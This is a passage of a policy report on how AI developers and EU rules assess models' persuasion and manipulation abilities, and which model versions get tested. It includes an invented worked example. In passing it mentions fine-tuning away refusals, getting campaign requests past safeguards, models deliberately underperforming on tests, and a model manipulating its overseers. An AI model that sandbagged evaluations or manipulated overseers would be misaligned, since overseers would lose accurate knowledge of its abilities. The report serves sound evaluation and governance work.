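Google DeepMind builds its safety policy around Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In September 2025, the company introduced a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour. The change has to be systematic and substantial and occur in "identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

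Google's threshold is less definite than Anthropic's because it specifies no share of steps or amount of oversight, and Google DeepMind (2026) still called it exploratory in March 2026. Google also describes the danger as arising in direct interactions between people and AI, so its threshold better fits a chatbot that persuaded people one at a time to give up their savings. A campaign in which Gemini wrote posts for thousands of readers who never talked to it would fit Anthropic's tiers more easily.

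Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework lists harmful manipulation under misuse, together with cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A separate part covers machine-learning research and misalignment, including a model's stealth and its awareness of its situation. A model that manipulated its own overseers without anyone's instructions would fit better there than under misuse.

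The choice of category affects which version to test. Evidence about misuse should come from a version that complies with harmful requests, but the Gemini 3 Pro that Akbulut and colleagues tested on people apparently still had its safety training. Google says it based its safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of its four main areas of risk. Google did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold for this risk. That result should be treated with caution because of the version tested and the size of the study, which FAR.AI has objected to.

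At fairly low cost, Google could test how much the version matters by repeating the finance study with the safety-trained model and a helpful-only one, using the same prompts and the same kind of participants. The sums in that study were hypothetical apart from a small bonus, so a more manipulative model would not put anyone's savings at risk. If the two versions influenced people equally, the existing results would be a fair guide to misuse.

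Google has measured its model's effect on people, and Anthropic has tested a version of its model that complies with requests, but neither company has published a study that does both.

### OpenAI's earlier tests and their removal

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model had medium persuasion risk if its writing changed beliefs about as effectively as typical human writing, and high risk if it could match someone capable of changing opinion across a country. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards.

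In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model before safeguards as borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category. Since the highest category determined the overall rating, persuasion alone raised that rating from low to medium. OpenAI had tested the model throughout its development and again just before launch, using several methods to bring out its abilities, including custom training where relevant. It tested persuasion in both writing and speech. GPT-4o's written arguments on political topics were not more persuasive than human ones overall, though they were more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons.

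GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025, and OpenAI still rated it for persuasion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, early testers found conversations with it more natural, and it had better emotional intelligence than earlier models. In one persuasion test, it played a con artist trying to get a donation from another language model, which had $100 to spend. GPT-4.5 often succeeded by asking for only two or three dollars. This tactic raises the share of attempts that succeed but not the amount of money collected, so the two measures could rank models differently.

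Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do before, and its harm has to be either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by using the Model Spec to set out how its models should behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse, including influence operations.

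There is a reasonable case for this. An influence campaign takes weeks, so a company has time to notice it and close the accounts, whereas closing an account is too late once someone has a recipe for a pathogen. Persuasion is also hard to measure, and a rating from games between language models may be a poor guide to how voters would respond. If OpenAI can detect campaigns on its own service, doing so may protect people better than scoring the model before release.

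But all three substitutes apply to people's use of OpenAI's own models and services. They can't stop someone who has stolen the weights or downloaded gpt-oss, which OpenAI released four months after the change. An election result is also hard to undo, even if the campaign behind it was slow.

When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it also stopped publishing a figure that would reveal a sudden rise in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues found such a rise between two releases of GPT-4o, the more persuasive of which dated from March 2025, a month before OpenAI dropped the category. Monitoring for misuse would not have detected the rise, because a model can persuade ordinary users without anyone breaking a rule.

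The July 2026 ratings follow the newer framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and as below High in AI self-improvement. It has no such rating for persuasion.

Dementaviciute and colleagues tested the largest of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only in its released form, which often corrected the false claims it was supposed to defend. Testing a helpful-only version would show how well the model could mislead without those corrections, but only OpenAI can easily make one.

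### xAI, Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory

xAI reported in 2025 that it had tested a near-final release checkpoint. Such a checkpoint is a good choice for finding out what users will get, provided that little changes before release. It is a poor choice for an upper estimate of persuasive ability, because it already has nearly all of its safety training. Given how much a refusal policy in the system prompt changed Grok 4's behaviour, a result from the checkpoint also means little without the prompt that went with it.

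Meta's Frontier AI Framework from February 2025 set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for persuasion. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, some of which Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive. A persuasion test before release would have been more useful for Llama than for a closed model, because Meta couldn't withdraw the weights afterwards.

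Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tests models from many developers. Its first risk report, from July 2025, used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines as limits that no model should cross. For persuasion and manipulation, it placed most models in the yellow zone because they were effective at influencing people. None crossed the red line. The 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, concentrated on models persuading other models. It is the source of the earlier comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7.

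The laboratory has no access to a helpful-only Gemini, so its results for closed models describe the released versions. It could do more with open models, such as fine-tuning GLM-4.7 to comply and to persuade. A ranking of both kinds can mislead if the open models are tested as downloaded, because an attacker could improve them much more easily than the closed ones.

### Which versions outside evaluators receive

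Anthropic runs most of its tests itself. Under its compliance framework, it also gives outside evaluators model versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. It considers the findings when making decisions about severe risks and whether to launch.

Evaluators who get both the trained model and a version without harmlessness training can tell a refusal from a lack of ability. If they get only the trained model, they may spend most of their time trying to get past its refusals, and a low score could mean that they ran out of time. If they get only the other version, they can't say how the model will treat ordinary users.

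Outsiders with this access may not have checked Anthropic's results on manipulation. Anthropic says it describes each outside contribution in the relevant section of the card, and the section on influence campaigns for Mythos 5.1 mentions none. For the November card, Mowshowitz's review lists the evaluator METR's work on the model's capabilities and the UK AI Security Institute's work in the chapter on alignment. An outside team could repeat the campaign test with a different model playing the audience, which would show how much the scores depend on using Claude to judge Claude.

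Researchers without a special arrangement with the developer can test only the models it releases to the public, as FAR.AI did for its attempt counts. FAR.AI was also able to make a version of GPT-4o that almost never refused, but only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for that model. When a developer doesn't offer fine-tuning, outside researchers can't use this method to separate a model's willingness to persuade from its ability.

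### Base models

The companies' published tests start from a model that has already had post-training. This is practical, since a base model is awkward to test and most attackers will never have one. Testing a base model could mainly add a measure of how well it predicts people, and none of the thresholds above includes prediction.

A developer could add such a measure with little extra work by testing the base model and the released version on recorded conversations, the same way the experiment proposed earlier would test its predictors. Anthropic already fine-tunes base models to test its defences against distillation, so it could prepare base models for this test too.

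The table compares the ratings and results that developers and Shanghai AI Laboratory have published.

| Developer and model | Threshold | Version tested | Who was persuaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Two tiers of harmful manipulation | Helpful-only variant; relation to the final snapshot not stated | Simulated users | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32; Tier 2 inconclusive |
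| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Same | Fully trained version | Nobody, because the model refused | Refused both scenarios; number of attempts not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | One exploratory level | Apparently the safety-trained model, judging by the related study | People | More attempts than earlier models; threshold not reached |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | Four levels of persuasion risk | Model before safeguards | People | Borderline medium |
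| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | None since April 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No persuasion rating |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, six models (2026) | Yellow and red lines | Released versions, at least for closed models | Other language models | Gemini 3 Pro reversed 98.8% of attitudes and GLM-4.7 97.1% |

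## Reading the results and reporting which version was tested

Results from several versions can show why a model is safe, and therefore what could make it unsafe. A model that can run an influence campaign but refuses to is safe only as long as it keeps refusing, while a model that lacks the skill is safe until further training adds it or someone finds a better way to use the model.

### What each pattern of results means

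| Result | What safety rests on | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All versions are weak | No safeguard, only the model's lack of skill | Stronger elicitation, and a repeat after each major update |
| The helpful-only version is strong and the released version refuses | Refusals and filters against users, weight security against thieves | Repeated attempts to get past the safeguards, including by fine-tuning |
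| The base model predicts people better, but no version is more persuasive | No safeguard yet | A conversation study in which a predictor made from the base model chooses the replies |
| The released version is more persuasive than the helpful-only one | Filters and monitoring at most, because the model complies | General tests of both versions, then fine-tuning of the released version |

Low scores are reassuring only if the test would have detected a strong persuader. The evaluator can check this by including an older model with a known effect. If that model shifted attitudes by 8 points in an earlier study and by almost nothing in this one, the test is probably at fault. Even when every version is a weak persuader, Bowen and colleagues recommend measuring refusals, because the developer will need refusals to be effective in later, more capable models.

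When the helpful-only version is strong and the released version refuses, Bowen and colleagues would allow restricted access through an API but not the release of the weights. They also want highly reliable safeguards before the developer offers fine-tuning. For persuasion, the evaluator should also try requests that don't reveal their purpose. Refusals protect very little if a model won't run a voter suppression campaign but will write forty gloomy posts about an election one at a time.

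In the third pattern, the base model might still help an attacker choose among a better writer's replies. An ordinary conversation study doesn't test this. If the predictor experiment proposed earlier shows that it does help, keeping the base weights secret becomes a safeguard.

When the released version is the most persuasive, the likely explanation is either that the developer made the helpful-only version badly or that later post-training added persuasive skill. The first is more likely if the helpful-only version also does worse on general tests. In either case, the helpful-only version's score is too low to serve as an upper estimate, and the evaluator should get one by fine-tuning the released version.

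### A worked example

Heron is an invented model, and all the numbers for it are invented too. Its developer wants to decide whether to offer it through an API and whether to publish the released weights. Before testing, the developer sets two limits:

- In conversation, an attacker using Heron should gain no more than 2 percentage points of persuasive effect over the best open model, prepared in the same way. The whole 95% uncertainty range has to be below that limit.
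- In a simulated campaign, Heron should score no more than 3 points above the same open model. For the API, the developer will accept a higher score if persistent users can get fewer than 5% of campaign requests past the safeguards in ten attempts.

The first round of tests gives these results:

| Measure | Base model | Helpful-only version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual changes in attitude | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
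| Persuasive effect on ordinary political issues, in points | 6.1, after light chat-tuning | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Campaign requests refused at the first attempt | Not tested | 2% | 98% |
| Simulated campaign, out of 32 | Not tested | 27 | Refused |

The conversation study has 2,000 people in each group. If attitudes vary by 15 points after adjustment for people's first ratings, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is

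1.96 × 15 × √(2/2,000) ≈ 0.9 points

The 0.4-point difference between the helpful-only and released versions could therefore be due to chance, and there is no sign that making the helpful-only version weakened Heron's persuasive skill.

The base model predicts people best, so the developer tests whether using it to choose replies increases the effect. At each turn, the helpful-only version writes 12 replies and a predictor chooses one. The effect is 10.9 points with a predictor made from the base model and 10.7 with one made from the released version. The developer finds no clear benefit from the base model, which it does not plan to publish anyway, so it uses the 10.7-point figure.

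Next, the developer fine-tunes the released version to comply and to persuade, and adds the same selection among replies, which raises the effect to 13.0 points. After the same treatment, the best open model reaches 10.0 points and a campaign score of 18. Finally, testers try to get 200 campaign requests past the deployed system's refusals and filters, with ten attempts at each, and succeed with three of them.

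| | API release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Most persuasive setup open to an attacker | Helpful-only version with selection, as an upper estimate: 10.7 points | Fine-tuned released version with selection: 13.0 points |
| Gain over the open model | 0.7 points (−0.2 to 1.6) | 3.0 points (2.1 to 3.9) |
| Campaigns | 1.5% of requests succeed (0.3% to 4.3%) | Score of 27, against 18 for the open model |
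| Decision | Release, without a fine-tuning service | Do not release |

Refusals and filters keep API users from running campaigns, so the developer has to keep testing these safeguards. Weight security also matters, because someone who stole the weights could repeat the fine-tuning and get the 13-point version.

A developer that tested only the released version would have seen a less persuasive model that refused nearly all harmful campaigns, and might have published the weights. The limits also affect the results. If the limit for conversations had been 4 points instead of 2, Heron would have passed that part of the test for open weights, but its campaign score would still have ruled out releasing them.

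### FAR.AI's case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues, writing for FAR.AI in March 2025, argued that developers should report results from before and after safeguards are applied. They found in a survey that developers rarely did. OpenAI came closest, reporting detailed results of both kinds for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude for weapons risks but did not report how often it refused or how the version with safeguards performed.

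Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune Gemini with no restrictions on the training data. Meta published a single sentence about Llama 3.1 and chemical and biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell from it which version Meta had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that it described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. Alibaba reported only a brief test of refusals for Qwen-2, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for DeepSeek-V3.

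#### The chemistry experiment

The researchers also tested four models themselves. They had no versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that relate to dangerous knowledge but are harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. The scores give a lower bound on what each model knows. To measure willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

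| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same amount of knowledge, but GPT-4o shared it far more often. The 50% rate is based on 39 requests, which gives it a margin of error of about 16 points. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the models is too large to be chance.

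*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, applies limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it describes as arbitrary. Under those limits, o1 could be suitable for an API as long as its weights were secure, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, and Claude and Gemini might have been safe even with broader access. The original paper also considers a knowledge limit of 80%, under which all four models might be suitable for release, though GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning for its successors.

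The method is harder to use for persuasion. Safety training may leave a model's knowledge of chemistry almost unchanged, and the researchers found that Llama 3 models kept their multiple-choice accuracy when fine-tuning removed most of their refusals. But post-training can change how persuasive a model is, so a score on harmless persuasion from either the released or the helpful-only version isn't a safe lower bound for the other.

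#### The proposals and what has changed

Bowen and colleagues proposed that developers report a model's capability without safeguards, its refusals with them, and how well the safeguards withstand attack. They also proposed that developers publish at least whether a model crosses each danger threshold, and give sensitive details to government bodies in confidence. Under their proposals, those bodies should also be able to run their own tests on the version without safeguards.

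Practice has moved some way towards this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to a helpful-only or base model, along with early checkpoints and final launch candidates of GPT-5 Thinking. The longest any evaluator had continuous access was two to three weeks.

There has been less progress on persuasion. Of the developers covered earlier, only Anthropic now reports results for both a helpful-only version and the trained version on the same persuasion test.

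### What the European Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm specific to such models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

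Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

#### Manipulation as a named risk

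The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four risks that every signatory must consider. One is harmful manipulation, which it defines as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at either very large groups or people whose decisions have serious consequences. The definition covers both an election campaign and a model that misleads a chief executive. It includes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as means of distortion.

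For each named risk, signatories have to define measurable tiers based on capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. They also have to leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests. Anthropic's inconclusive result for its higher tier fits poorly with these requirements, because the model may have reached the last tier Anthropic defined. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, but by signing the Code it still committed to assessing manipulation.

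#### Elicitation and the choice of version

Evaluators must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deliberate underperformance by the model. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are testing. If a scammer could have a model write 12 replies and pick the best, a test with one reply per turn doesn't meet this requirement.

The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight AI companies' reporting against this standard. The methods it found include giving models more computing time in cybersecurity and weapons tests.

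The Code's definition of "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations", and widely used versions. Testing teams must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes access to the version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version "if it exists".

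Under the elicitation standard, a developer has to match the relevant attackers, so it has to remove refusals by fine-tuning if they can. This is true even though the last three words could be taken to mean that it doesn't have to make a helpful-only version. Teams also need enough engineering support to find refusals that lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates".

The chapter does not name the base model. The base model could count as the version with the fewest safety mitigations, because it has not been trained to refuse, but the wording leaves this unclear. The chapter does include logits, the raw numbers behind a model's token probabilities, in the access that testers should get where appropriate. An evaluator needs these for a prediction test.

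Before release, signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited", and show how scores differ between versions. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Bowen and colleagues quote an earlier draft that asked for a comparison "with and without" safeguards. The final wording is less direct, so a developer could claim to have fully elicited a version that still refuses. The public may also see much less than the AI Office, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

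#### Testing after updates

Signatories must run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an independent evaluator, places the lighter tests after each post-training phase and before new teams get access. It cites Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with the large pretraining run, so a base model and everything the provider later trains from it count as one model.

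A developer must update the Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include material changes in capability or propensity "through further post-training". If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

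The Code doesn't define how large a change in persuasiveness is material. An increase like the 3.50 points between two GPT-4o releases would be a strong candidate, but a developer has to test for such an increase to know it happened. With the earlier sample-size formula and a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a difference that large takes 16 × 15² / 3.5², or about 300 people per group. A developer could run a test of that size after every major round of post-training.

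Testing continues after release. Signatories must give outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

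#### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models, require changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models.

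In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has also described its approach as "constructive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

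The AI Office may struggle to check many persuasion studies itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. The experts who led work on the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit.

### Costs and hazards of testing more versions

Persuasion studies with people get expensive when they have to detect small differences. Detecting a difference of 0.80 points between versions would take 5,500 people per group, according to the earlier calculation. A study with three versions and a control group would therefore need 22,000 people and cost $110,000 in payments, assuming $5 each. The same study would need 2,640 people and cost $13,200 if it only had to detect a difference of 2.32 points.

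Even the larger sum is small for a company that trains frontier models, but recruiting people and checking transcripts can delay a release. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), the AI Office and the Commission's research centre have studied how tests can be informative without being too burdensome.

Developers can reduce the burden by screening with simulated listeners first and recruiting people only for the comparisons that could change a decision. The Code also lets them reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

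Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need both results, even when one is good, to plan for stronger models and for safeguards that fail. This answers a more basic objection, that a developer might see no need to test refusals if the helpful-only version is harmless, or to measure what the model can do without refusals if they are reliable. Persuasion adds another reason to test both versions, because the released version can be more persuasive than the helpful-only one. A weak result from the helpful-only version therefore doesn't show that the released version is harmless.

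Making more dangerous versions of a model is itself risky because someone could steal or misuse them. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend strict security and restricted access.

How much the hazard grows depends on the version. The base model exists whether or not anyone tests it. A helpful-only version saves a thief the work of removing refusals, though this has taken little effort with older models. A version fine-tuned to persuade is worth more to a thief because it contains the results of weeks of work. The developer should delete that version after testing, unless retesting requires it, and should protect the training data and reward model as carefully as the version itself.

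Worst-case results can also mislead the public. A headline that Heron shifts attitudes by 13 points would describe a version that no customer can use, and might advertise the method to attackers. But publishing only the 9.4-point figure and the refusals would mislead people about what could happen if the model were stolen. The developer can publish both figures, state which version each describes and what access that version requires, and send the details of the fine-tuning only to the regulator.

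### What a report should state

A reader can judge a persuasion evaluation only if the report states:

- which version the evaluator tested, how it was made and how it relates to the released weights
- the system prompt, filters, reasoning settings and any fallback model
- how often each version refused, and whether the scores count refusals as zero
- the prompts, selection and fine-tuning used to bring out the model's abilities, and why the work stopped
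- whether the targets were people or models, how many there were and what the control group did
- the results for every version, with uncertainty ranges, and those of an existing model prepared in the same way
- the threshold, when the developer set it, and which safeguard the release decision depends on
- the test date, any later changes to the model and what would trigger a new test
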